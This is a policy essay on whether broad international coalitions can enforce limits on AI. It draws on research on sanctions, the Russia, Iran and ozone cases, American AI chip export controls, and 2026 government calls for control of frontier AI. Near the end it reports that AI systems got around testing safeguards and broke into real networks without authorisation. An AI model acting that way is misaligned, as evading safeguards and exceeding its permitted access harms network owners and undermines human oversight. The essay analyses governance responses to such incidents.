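On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. But only about forty governments imposed substantial sanctions, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of the EU. The other hundred or so governments that voted for the demand kept trading with Russia.

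Voting against Russia required little of a government and created no duty to impose sanctions. Russia could veto any binding measure in the Security Council, so each government had to decide for itself whether to impose sanctions. Nearly all that did were in Europe or had a defence treaty with Washington, though Singapore was an exception. But Turkey, a NATO member, voted against Russia and did not join the sanctions. Brazil and Mexico made the same choice.

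Some governments may have stayed out of the sanctions on Russia because they distrusted the enforcers' motives. In April 2022 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said he wanted to see Russia "weakened", which was easy to read as an admission that the sanctions were meant to cripple a rival. But a government that only wanted cheap oil would also have stayed out. India had bought little Russian oil before the war and became one of Russia's largest customers once the discounts appeared.

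India had never agreed to any sanctions, so it was not exactly evading them. From December 2022 the G7 countries even tried to keep Russian oil flowing, as long as the price stayed below a cap. Evasion was clearer when traders in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and Central Asia resold Western electronics to Russia. In December 2023 the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry. Banks in several of these places then became much more reluctant to handle Russian payments, although their governments had not changed their view of the war. The sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia but did not stop it in its first years.

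### Do wider coalitions achieve more?

Threats and payments of this kind are common. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, studied 99 sanctions cases since 1945. One state generally takes the lead and the others are tempted to free-ride, so the leader links the sanctions to something else that the others want or fear. The others have to believe the leader's threats and promises, which are more credible if it has already accepted heavy costs or committed itself through an international institution, because backing down would then be embarrassing. Martin found that costly measures by the leader coincided with high levels of cooperation. In an earlier book, Martin (1992) describes multilateral sanctions as coercive in origin as well as in their effect on the target.

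Martin's result fits the pipeline dispute, where the leader spared its own farmers and lost its allies. But a grave danger might make both the leader and its partners more willing to accept losses, in which case the leader's sacrifice needn't have persuaded anyone. Martin also points out that when every state waits for another to take the lead, nobody imposes sanctions, and the case never enters a database of sanctions. This research would therefore miss a shared danger that every state left for others to deal with.

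Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, measured how much help countries leading sanctions get from others and whether it works. The leading country got no cooperation in 55.5% of his 110 cases and significant cooperation in only 9.1%. The coalitions with significant cooperation accounted for 56% of the target's trade on average, compared with 18% for leading countries that got no help.

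Drezner used the same cases to find that ad hoc coalitions do worse than a single state unless an international organisation backs them. He graded cooperation in four levels, from none to significant. In his regression, each step up lowers the expected score for the size of concessions by about 0.6 without an organisation and raises it by about 0.3 with one. Compared with a state acting alone without an organisation, the widest ad hoc coalition would score about 1.8 lower, and the widest coalition with an organisation's backing about 0.5 higher. The 0.5 figure is shaky because organisations supported only 24 of the sanctions efforts.

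Drezner cites the American grain embargo as an example of a collapsing coalition. When the United States stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, the other main exporters promised within days not to take advantage of the embargo. Argentina dropped out after the Soviets offered it 25% above the market price. Australia and Canada gradually followed, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year.

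The temptation to drop out of a coalition can grow as more countries join. Suppose five countries sell memory chips to T. The price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell, and the chips cost nothing to make. If each country chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others sell, each sells 2 units at a price of 2 and earns 4. If four of them join an embargo, the fifth can sell 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36. Joining would have cost it 4 in lost sales at the start, but now costs it 36. An organisation can help by paying wavering members, as the UN did for some of Iraq's neighbours after 1990, and by reassuring each member that the others are still complying.

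Drezner also tested whether appeals to principle attract support, and found that leaders who accused the target of violating a state's territorial sovereignty were not significantly more likely to get an organisation's backing. A violation of sovereignty differs from a shared catastrophe because most states are in no danger from an invasion far away. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that states will enforce a rule just because they agree with it.

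Later research with more cases is more favorable to coalitions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) covers 1,412 threats and sanctions. If success means the target gave in at least partly, 51% of multilateral efforts succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan 2009) had found a similar advantage in an earlier version of the data, but the advantage depended on the number of issues in dispute and on whether an institution was involved.

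*Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan 2002) examines why the number of issues matters, using spatial models, which treat each government's preferred outcome as a point on one or more scales. If A and B want only a cap on training, they can compromise on how low it should be. If A also wants T to reduce its navy, T can offer the cap alone, and B may be satisfied and leave the coalition. An enforcer that adds demands aimed at its rival's power may therefore lose partners even if none of them question its motive.

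The newer figures come from a different mix of disputes. Almost half of the 1,412 cases are about trade alone, and 40% never went beyond a threat. The 51% and 31% are also plain averages, which don't account for the possibility that leaders find partners more easily when the target is weak. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tried to address such problems by testing 18 possible causes of success in every combination, using 262,143 statistical models. Only severe costs for the target and the involvement of an international institution were reliably linked to success for both threats and imposed sanctions. Having several senders was one of the 18 possible causes but was not reliably linked to success for both.

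A table in Cato Unbound, an online journal, updates the older database to 2014 and separates American efforts with partners from those without. Between 1914 and 1969, the United States succeeded in 10 of 19 cases alone and 7 of 17 with partners. Between 1970 and 2014, it succeeded in 11 of 54 alone and 25 of 57 with partners. Partners may have become more useful as targets found more places to buy and sell, although there are too few early cases to support much of a comparison.

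In *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014), the political scientist Bryan Early and a co-author theorise that smaller organisations have an advantage in helping sanctions succeed. If so, an enforcer might have to choose between a diverse organisation, which would best convince outsiders, and a small one, which would best hold its members together.

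In his research on sanctions evasion, Early distinguishes third states that trade with a target for profit from those that give it aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. The profit-seekers are often allies of the state that imposed the sanctions, partly because they expect it to forgive them. So even if C is friendly with A, it may keep selling chips to T.

### How much did motive matter?

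The cases seem at first to support the claim that fear of a shared disaster builds the broadest coalitions. Every country joined the ozone treaty, which addressed a danger they all faced. Most other governments rejected the policy behind the American sanctions of 2018, and few joined willingly.

But the ozone treaty also had cheap substitutes, payments for poorer members and penalties for outsiders. Any one of these would have made the coalition broader, and we can't tell how broad it would have been without them. To isolate the effect of motive, we would need two coalitions that differed in the enforcer's motive but were alike in what members gave up to join, what the leader paid them, how many were its allies and how much they needed its market. No two of these cases meet those conditions.

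The cases show that governments can support a cause without helping to enforce it, and that companies can comply with enforcement their governments oppose. Most of the world condemned Russia's invasion without imposing sanctions, and European firms obeyed American sanctions on Iran that their own governments condemned. Motive probably affects whether governments help willingly more than it affects whether their companies comply. This matters if the target can wait, because unwilling partners are likely to leave when the leader's threats weaken or someone offers them a better deal.

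The ozone treaty may also be a poor guide to AI because countries could give up CFCs and still run refrigerators with other coolants. Countries that obey a cap on training would have to forgo more powerful models, which so far have no safe substitute.

| Episode | Danger named | What the enforcer could gain | Who joined | Who evaded or refused | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, to 1994 | Soviet military strength | A lasting technological lead over the Soviet bloc | Most of NATO and Japan | Some firms in member states | Controls lasted, but only on strategic goods |
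| Pipeline sanctions, 1981–82 | Soviet-backed repression in Poland | A weaker Soviet economy and less European dependence on Soviet gas | European firms, briefly | European governments, then their firms | Washington dropped the sanctions |
| Iran, 2006–15 | An Iranian nuclear weapon | Containment of a hostile regional power | The Security Council, the EU and, under American pressure, many oil buyers | Smugglers and some continuing oil buyers | Iran accepted limits in 2015 |
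| Iran, 2018–25 | Iran's nuclear programme, missiles and armed allies | The same, on terms Washington set alone | Many European firms, against their governments' wishes | Chinese refineries | Iran abandoned its limits |
| Iran, from September 2025 | Iran's enriched uranium and obstruction of inspectors | Containment of Iran and renewed leverage in talks | Formally, every UN member | Russia and China denied that the sanctions were valid | Iran moved to suspend an inspection agreement |
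| Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | Skin cancer and other harm from ozone loss | Sales of substitutes, and factories that stayed at home | Every UN member | Smugglers and illegal producers of CFC-11 | Members ended most uses of CFCs |
| Russia, from 2022 | Conquest of a neighbour | A weaker military rival | About forty governments, mostly European or allied with Washington | Resellers of electronics; India and China bought more oil | A costlier war, but no early withdrawal |

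## How have China and third states responded to American AI chip controls?

The American controls on AI chips are the closest current case to enforcement of an AI agreement, although China never agreed to limit its AI and so can't end the controls by returning to compliance. Almost everyone involved loses a good deal from them, and the United States defends them largely as a way to keep its lead over a rival. It also needs help from countries with little stake in that lead, much as a state enforcing an AI agreement would need help from third states.

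### What the United States restricted, and why

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first sweeping controls. They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and equipment for making advanced semiconductors, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

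BIS usually gave a military reason for the controls. Its October 2023 announcement of the second round, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, cites concerns about China's military modernisation. Its December 2024 announcement of the third round, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, names advanced weapons and AI as the uses BIS wanted to prevent. But lawyers analysing the second round for clients concluded that the bureau's main concern was maintaining American leadership in AI, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors* (2023).

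The two reasons overlap, because a weaker Chinese army is also a relative gain for the United States. Neither amounts to the dominance belief.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced quotas, and China and other states under an American arms embargo remained barred. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of the most powerful closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule's stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted safety and security measures. This is the closest the controls have come to reflecting the catastrophe belief, since a malicious actor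 could be anyone, but the tiers depended on a country's relationship with Washington as well as on its safeguards.

The rule never came into operation because the Trump administration said in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American partners and allies and the industry had protested. Their protests may not have been decisive, because the new administration had its own reasons to drop an inherited rule.

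### Selling what the rules call dangerous

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 is an advanced chip but not Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. By May 2026 the government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data cited in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

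Washington asks Malaysia to give up business on the grounds that Chinese access to American chips is a security threat, but it tolerates that access when the US government collects a quarter of the price. Malaysia can reasonably ask why, since the payment doesn't make the chips less useful to the Chinese army.

The argument for selling China older chips is that doing so can preserve America's lead. An older chip may help China without letting it catch up, and a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from a Chinese chipmaker. One condition of the January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, closely fits this reasoning. It limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American purchases double, so does the Chinese allowance, which means the rule sets no absolute ceiling on how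 much computing power China can acquire. An enforcer that feared a disaster from any source would need such a ceiling for both China and itself.

(The same rule also requires buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, which would help against misuse by third parties.)

The United States has also used an export control in bargaining. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers everywhere need. After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce, BIS (2025) suspended the new restrictions for a year. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* summarises a later notice that prolonged the suspension. This shows that a target that controls a scarce input can get the enforcer to suspend its restrictions.

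This does not prove that American officials invented the danger, and they disagree with each other about the controls. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher controls, and that Trump defended Lutnick on the ground that he had tried to avoid damaging relations with China. But the resulting policy treated Chinese access to chips as negotiable.

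### The rule of November 2026

As direct sales to China became harder, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. Some chips were probably also sent on to China.

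In November 2026 a scandal forced politicians to confront this trade. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Four days later the Commerce Department announced a rule that, according to BIS (2026), is meant to stop anyone from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The announcement describes the United States as the global leader in the technology and commits it to promoting American products for legitimate commercial use. Unusually, the bureau added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

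Under the rule, anyone shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now needs an American licence, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A similar requirement, with different exceptions, applies to shipments to the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

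Second, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any data centre worldwide that sells large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission to start selling this much computing power to such customers.

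The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains, though the Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* gives a date 90 days later. The 90 days apply only to data centres that were already selling significant computing power to Chinese companies. To continue, they must have a licence by 17 February 2027, and an application alone is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

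The threshold is far from a safety limit, by rough arithmetic. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. 750 of them would then take about 39 days to complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. So a Chinese company that was the only such customer of a large foreign data centre could exceed the treaty's cap in under six weeks without triggering the new threshold. An American company could use any number of chips. The rule also abolishes the January 2025 control on model weights, which a government chiefly worried about the spread of dangerous models would have had reason to keep.

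The exemption for American companies has a plausible security rationale, because Washington can inspect and punish them more easily than foreign companies, and they remain subject to the worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers. But it gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which must apply and wait for each licence. When Washington's sanctions spared American interests in 1982, Europeans saw them as self-serving, and Southeast Asian companies could easily see the exemption the same way.

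The legal basis is also contentious. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its rules, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also asked Congress for a law to cover remote access. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered chips exported to a foreign data centre mainly for a Chinese company's use, and it invites companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. A third state might accept the American aim and still object to BIS reinterpreting its rules retroactively.

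### Beijing's protest

China responded the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese high-tech industry without justification, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry complained that the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

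Both ministries presented the rule as an attack on other countries' trade as well as China's. This argument is the most likely to appeal to Malaysia or Brazil, which may be indifferent to the success of Chinese AI companies but do care whether Washington can decide who their customers are. The ministries also said the rule contradicted understandings between Trump and Xi, who were about to meet in Shenzhen.

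Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* quotes Chen Hong, of East China Normal University, who calls the policy "technological containment" driven by political pressure and power struggles in Washington. The Chinese Communist Party owns the newspaper, so it was unlikely to publish a more favorable view. But Chen's account of American politics resembles what US lawyers and journalists wrote that week.

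China can retaliate through its controls on critical minerals. Leah Fahy of Capital Economics told The Straits Times that Beijing might first appeal to Trump directly and then tighten these controls, in which case the truce would "have all but broken down". The truce was already due to expire in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A senior White House official reportedly said that export controls would not be up for negotiation in Shenzhen, but Beijing had some reason to doubt this because its rare-earth controls had succeeded a year earlier.

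China's hostility to American chip controls is weak evidence of how it would treat a limit that also bound the United States, because the controls offer China nothing in return for restraint.

### The five countries

Southeast Asian governments responded much more mildly. On the day of the announcement, Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). It began talks with Washington on "trusted access" to chips for its companies. Singapore's ministers have long said that it must carry out UN sanctions but has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral measures. Its statement is consistent with that position, since a government can refuse to condone smuggling without endorsing the rule the smugglers broke.

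Malaysia has more to lose, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and some of the demand comes from China. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia still told its data centres to follow the US rules. Three days before the American announcement, its trade ministry had said it was checking with customs officials whether companies had re-exported imported chips. Its trade minister also said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

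Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that her government was prepared and would look more closely at data centres, because it did not want Thailand to become a hub for re-exporting American goods to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks missing the chips they should have held. Any response from Brazil's government attracted little notice abroad.

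These governments talked about their reputation, investments and laws. In the remarks Ang reports, none cites the danger of Chinese AI, or of AI in general, as a reason to cooperate. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that governments in the region had tried to stay neutral and welcome data centres from both the United States and China.

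The rule gives governments reasons to cooperate, whatever they think of it. When BIS decides on a licence for one of the five countries, it will consider how effective that country's own export controls are and how well its government works with the bureau, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports from them. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that foreigners involved in evasion could be put on an American blacklist. BIS can add more countries to the list of five, so governments not on it also have reason to be careful.

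Malaysia's compliance looks like acquiescence. It could lose its chip supply and part of its American export market if it refused, and helping improves its chance of getting licences. We therefore can't infer from its compliance whether it thinks the United States is entitled to make the rule.

The previous eighteen months are more revealing. From May 2025 the Trump administration had shelved the worldwide licence requirement without replacing it, so companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence, and Chinese customers could rent them. The governments of the region welcomed the investment. If they had independently feared Chinese access to computing power, they could have restricted it themselves. (They may also have assumed that Washington didn't mind, given what BIS had said about computing services.)

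Acquiescence may not be the only reason these governments acted. The Indonesian raid and the Malaysian checks came before the rule, and no government likes smugglers who falsify its customs records. Wihardja thinks stronger export controls could benefit the region by making investors trust it more. These shared interests are real, but they concern orderly trade and apply equally to other smuggled goods, such as cigarettes.

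American allies have also had to adapt. Under the new rule, factories that make advanced AI chips need a licence to deliver them unless the designer has BIS's approval or comes from a list of favoured places. Israel isn't on the list, so Israeli designers without individual approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight. Japan and the Netherlands had earlier joined the controls on chipmaking equipment unwillingly, by Paul Triolo's account. The United States has therefore obtained fairly broad restrictions from governments with quite different aims.

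### What China offers instead

China has tried to benefit from resentment of the controls. In 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which passed without a vote. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and said China was willing to share its experience and products, particularly with the Global South. Xi made a similar point in Shanghai a year later, when he spoke of a "solo performance" by one country.

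An invitation to help found an organisation has obvious appeal for a government that American officials have just labelled a diversion risk. It offers that government a say, which the licensing rule doesn't. But Malaysia's data centres most need advanced chips, and China can't yet offer any as good as Nvidia's, which is why its own companies go to such trouble to rent American ones.

China does have AI models to offer. Charu Chanana of Saxo, an investment bank, told The Straits Times that cheaper Chinese models had won users abroad, including American businesses. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. A country that has downloaded one doesn't need Beijing's permission to keep using it, which gives China less leverage than it would have by supplying chips, since it could stop the shipments. This should partly reassure third states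 that fear Chinese dominance, but it makes open models more worrying to anyone who fears a catastrophe from misuse, because China can't recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it.

Giving away models is also weak evidence of China's motive, because a follower that wanted to overtake the leader would do the same to win users and weaken the leader's companies. A third state doesn't have to decide what China's motive is. It can join an organisation in Shanghai and apply for licences in Washington in the same week without showing which power it thinks is in the right.

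### How long can acquiescence last?

Chinese companies have repeatedly found new ways to obtain American computing power. After October 2022 Nvidia sold them chips designed to fall just below the limits, and BIS lowered the limits a year later. Chinese firms could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS had required licences for such sales since 2023 but had to issue guidance clarifying this in May 2026, Quartz (2026) reports. Chinese AI companies then turned to renting. When they heard about the latest rule, they tried to reserve capacity in foreign data centres before it arrived, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). In principle they can still rent computing power inside the United States, though The Straits Times' analysis doubts that large American cloud companies would risk serving them.

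Smuggling takes more effort but can be lucrative. In one American case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, so that inspectors would mistake the dummies for the real servers, which went to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker.

Such cases don't show how many chips reach China in total, since undetected smuggling doesn't lead to indictments. But the alleged Megaspeed purchases can be compared with legal sales. If the chips cost $30,000 each (an assumed round figure), $7.5 billion would buy 250,000 of them. The US government approved more than three times as many for Chinese companies in about six months. The approved chips weren't necessarily delivered, and they were probably less powerful on average. Still, the comparison suggests that US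 licensing decisions may matter as much to China's supply as smuggling through Malaysia.

Unwilling partners particularly weaken chip controls, because catching smugglers depends on local officials searching thoroughly. An American agency can trace a shipment to Jakarta, but it needs Indonesian police to search the building. Indonesia has no dedicated export-control law, and Thailand hasn't fully implemented its own. A government that complies only to keep its licences will do what Washington can observe and may not do much else, whereas one that feared the chips themselves would have a reason to search warehouses the Americans hadn't asked about.

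Evading the controls still takes money and time. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that he expected months of delay for new projects with Chinese links, and that lenders would hold back if nobody could say when chips would arrive. Controls that can be evaded may still preserve a lead if they slow the rival enough, but they would be much less useful for preventing a catastrophe, because a single undetected project might be enough to cause one.

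In the longer run, US leverage depends on how much better American chips are than the alternatives. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* notes that China is investing heavily in its own chips. Each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy them. The November rule is also meant to slow this, by making it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan. Bessent estimates that China is many years behind. If he is right, Washington can keep getting Malaysia to comply without persuading it of anything. If Chinese chips become good enough sooner, Malaysian data centres could use them to serve Chinese customers without asking BIS, and the United States would be left with only the threat of import restrictions.

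Responses to the 17 February 2027 deadline should provide better evidence of motives than the November statements. Data centres with large Chinese customers will have to obtain a licence, drop the customers or risk losing future chip supplies. Some may also split their business among unconnected sites to keep each one below the threshold. Whether Malaysian or Thai officials look for data centres that do this before an American agency asks them to would be better evidence of their motives than any instruction to comply.

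## Can fear of a shared catastrophe hold a broad coalition together?

Governments in Southeast Asia went along with the American chip rule to protect their chip supply and their reputation as trading partners. A coalition whose members feared the AI itself might need much less pushing. The case for expecting one has four premises:

1. An AI disaster would reach every state.
2. Governments believe this.
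3. They believe that enforcing limits would make a disaster less likely.
4. They are willing to bear part of the cost.

A government that rejects any of the last three has no reason to join out of fear. If the first is false, a coalition might still form, but members could leave once they realized that the disaster would mostly hit others.

### Would every state suffer?

Borders would not stop an escaped superintelligence or an engineered pandemic, but other disasters would harm some countries more than others. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) also consider a simultaneous failure at the few companies that supply most AI, which could take down banks, hospitals and food distribution. A country whose hospitals still use paper records would lose less, at least until the disruption reached it through trade. Two governments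 that both fear "an AI catastrophe" can therefore have different events in mind, and only some of those events give poor countries as much reason to contribute as rich ones.

The break-ins of 2026 crossed borders and hit countries that had no part in building the AI. Uppsala University (2026) identifies two concerns for a country like Sweden, which can't build frontier models. The first is that Europe gets its strongest cyber capability from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. The second is that access to the models doesn't address the technology's risks. To address those, Sweden would need a say in how companies train the models and how fast. The same incident can strengthen both the fear of depending on a stronger power, which leads a government to seek more AI, and the catastrophe belief, which leads it to seek restraint.

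### What did governments sign?

On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text says that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

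The 22 signatories, all in office, came from 20 countries and the European Commission. (The figure of 22 countries in press reports is the number of signatures, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) Eleven of the countries are European, and the rest are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American government was on the list, and neither were the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan.

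A year earlier, 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Sitting leaders' signatures count for more because former leaders can't commit their countries to anything, but the sitting leaders who signed the September call didn't commit theirs to much. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. It doesn't mention penalties either.

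The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report based on POLITICO's. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, said that he and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, were not predicting doom. He worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems that kill. These are mostly fears of catastrophe short of human extinction, which may be why so many governments could sign. They also give governments less reason to accept large sacrifices than a fear of extinction would.

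The governments pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly consume AI and don't host the companies that make it, as Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* notes, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. Støre recalled that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, replied to his message in ten minutes with "Of course. We're in." Carney had presumably thought about the matter before, since he had his own proposal for a global body on technological stability, but a leader who can agree that quickly probably isn't giving up much.

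President Macron tried to get firmer commitments in Paris on 9 November. Six governments signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). All but France had already signed in September. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the findings that aren't sensitive.

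The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of their governments was among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. Although the short list of signatories partly reflects the guest list and the declaration remains open, a text with more specific promises had attracted fewer governments.

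Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr give the largest figure, writing that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their article without naming the call. They may mean the Finnish and Norwegian call, counting later signatures, although that text only asks governments to explore the idea.

### Did the break-ins change any government's position?

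Reports of AI systems entering real networks changed what some leaders said and when they said it. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch) describes these reports as the trigger for the September call. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (*Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, The Straits Times).

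The mood was different before the incidents. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues described a deadlock in which middle powers worried so much about access to frontier AI that they had little interest in strict rules. In June, an adviser told a meeting in Ottawa that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the leverage. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* also reports that Carney agreed that month that the United States could lead an AI coalition. By September, he was backing a call that the United States had refused to join.

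The break-ins came between those two positions, but they weren't the only influence on him. He had been urging middle powers to act together since January. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that another reason to act without Washington was that he heard the American president saying only beating China mattered. So these leaders' belief that American policy was aimed at beating China may have helped bring them together, along with the danger from AI.

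Changes in policy are harder to find than changes in tone. Britain is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The United States didn't change its position in September, when Michael Kratsios, who runs science and technology policy at the White House, told the UN that the speed of progress was no reason to constrain AI with new structures of global governance.

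The president of the European Commission signed a call for mandatory testing, but according to Gopal and Manjunath, two Indian professors who write a newspaper column on technology, the EU had delayed key rules in its own AI Act and exempted pre-release testing. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, told cash.ch that a treaty would take years, while the EU and the United States could hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against computer break-ins. A government really alarmed by the summer's events could have started by enforcing those laws.

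The modest effects of these relatively small incidents fit the view of Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect rapid progress only when inaction becomes too harmful to ignore, as it did after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08. However, they also discuss COVID-19, which reached practically every country. The first two premises were true in that case, yet the response was disjointed, and many governments secured vaccines for their own people first. After an AI disaster, governments might likewise try to secure the best defensive AI before they discussed limits.

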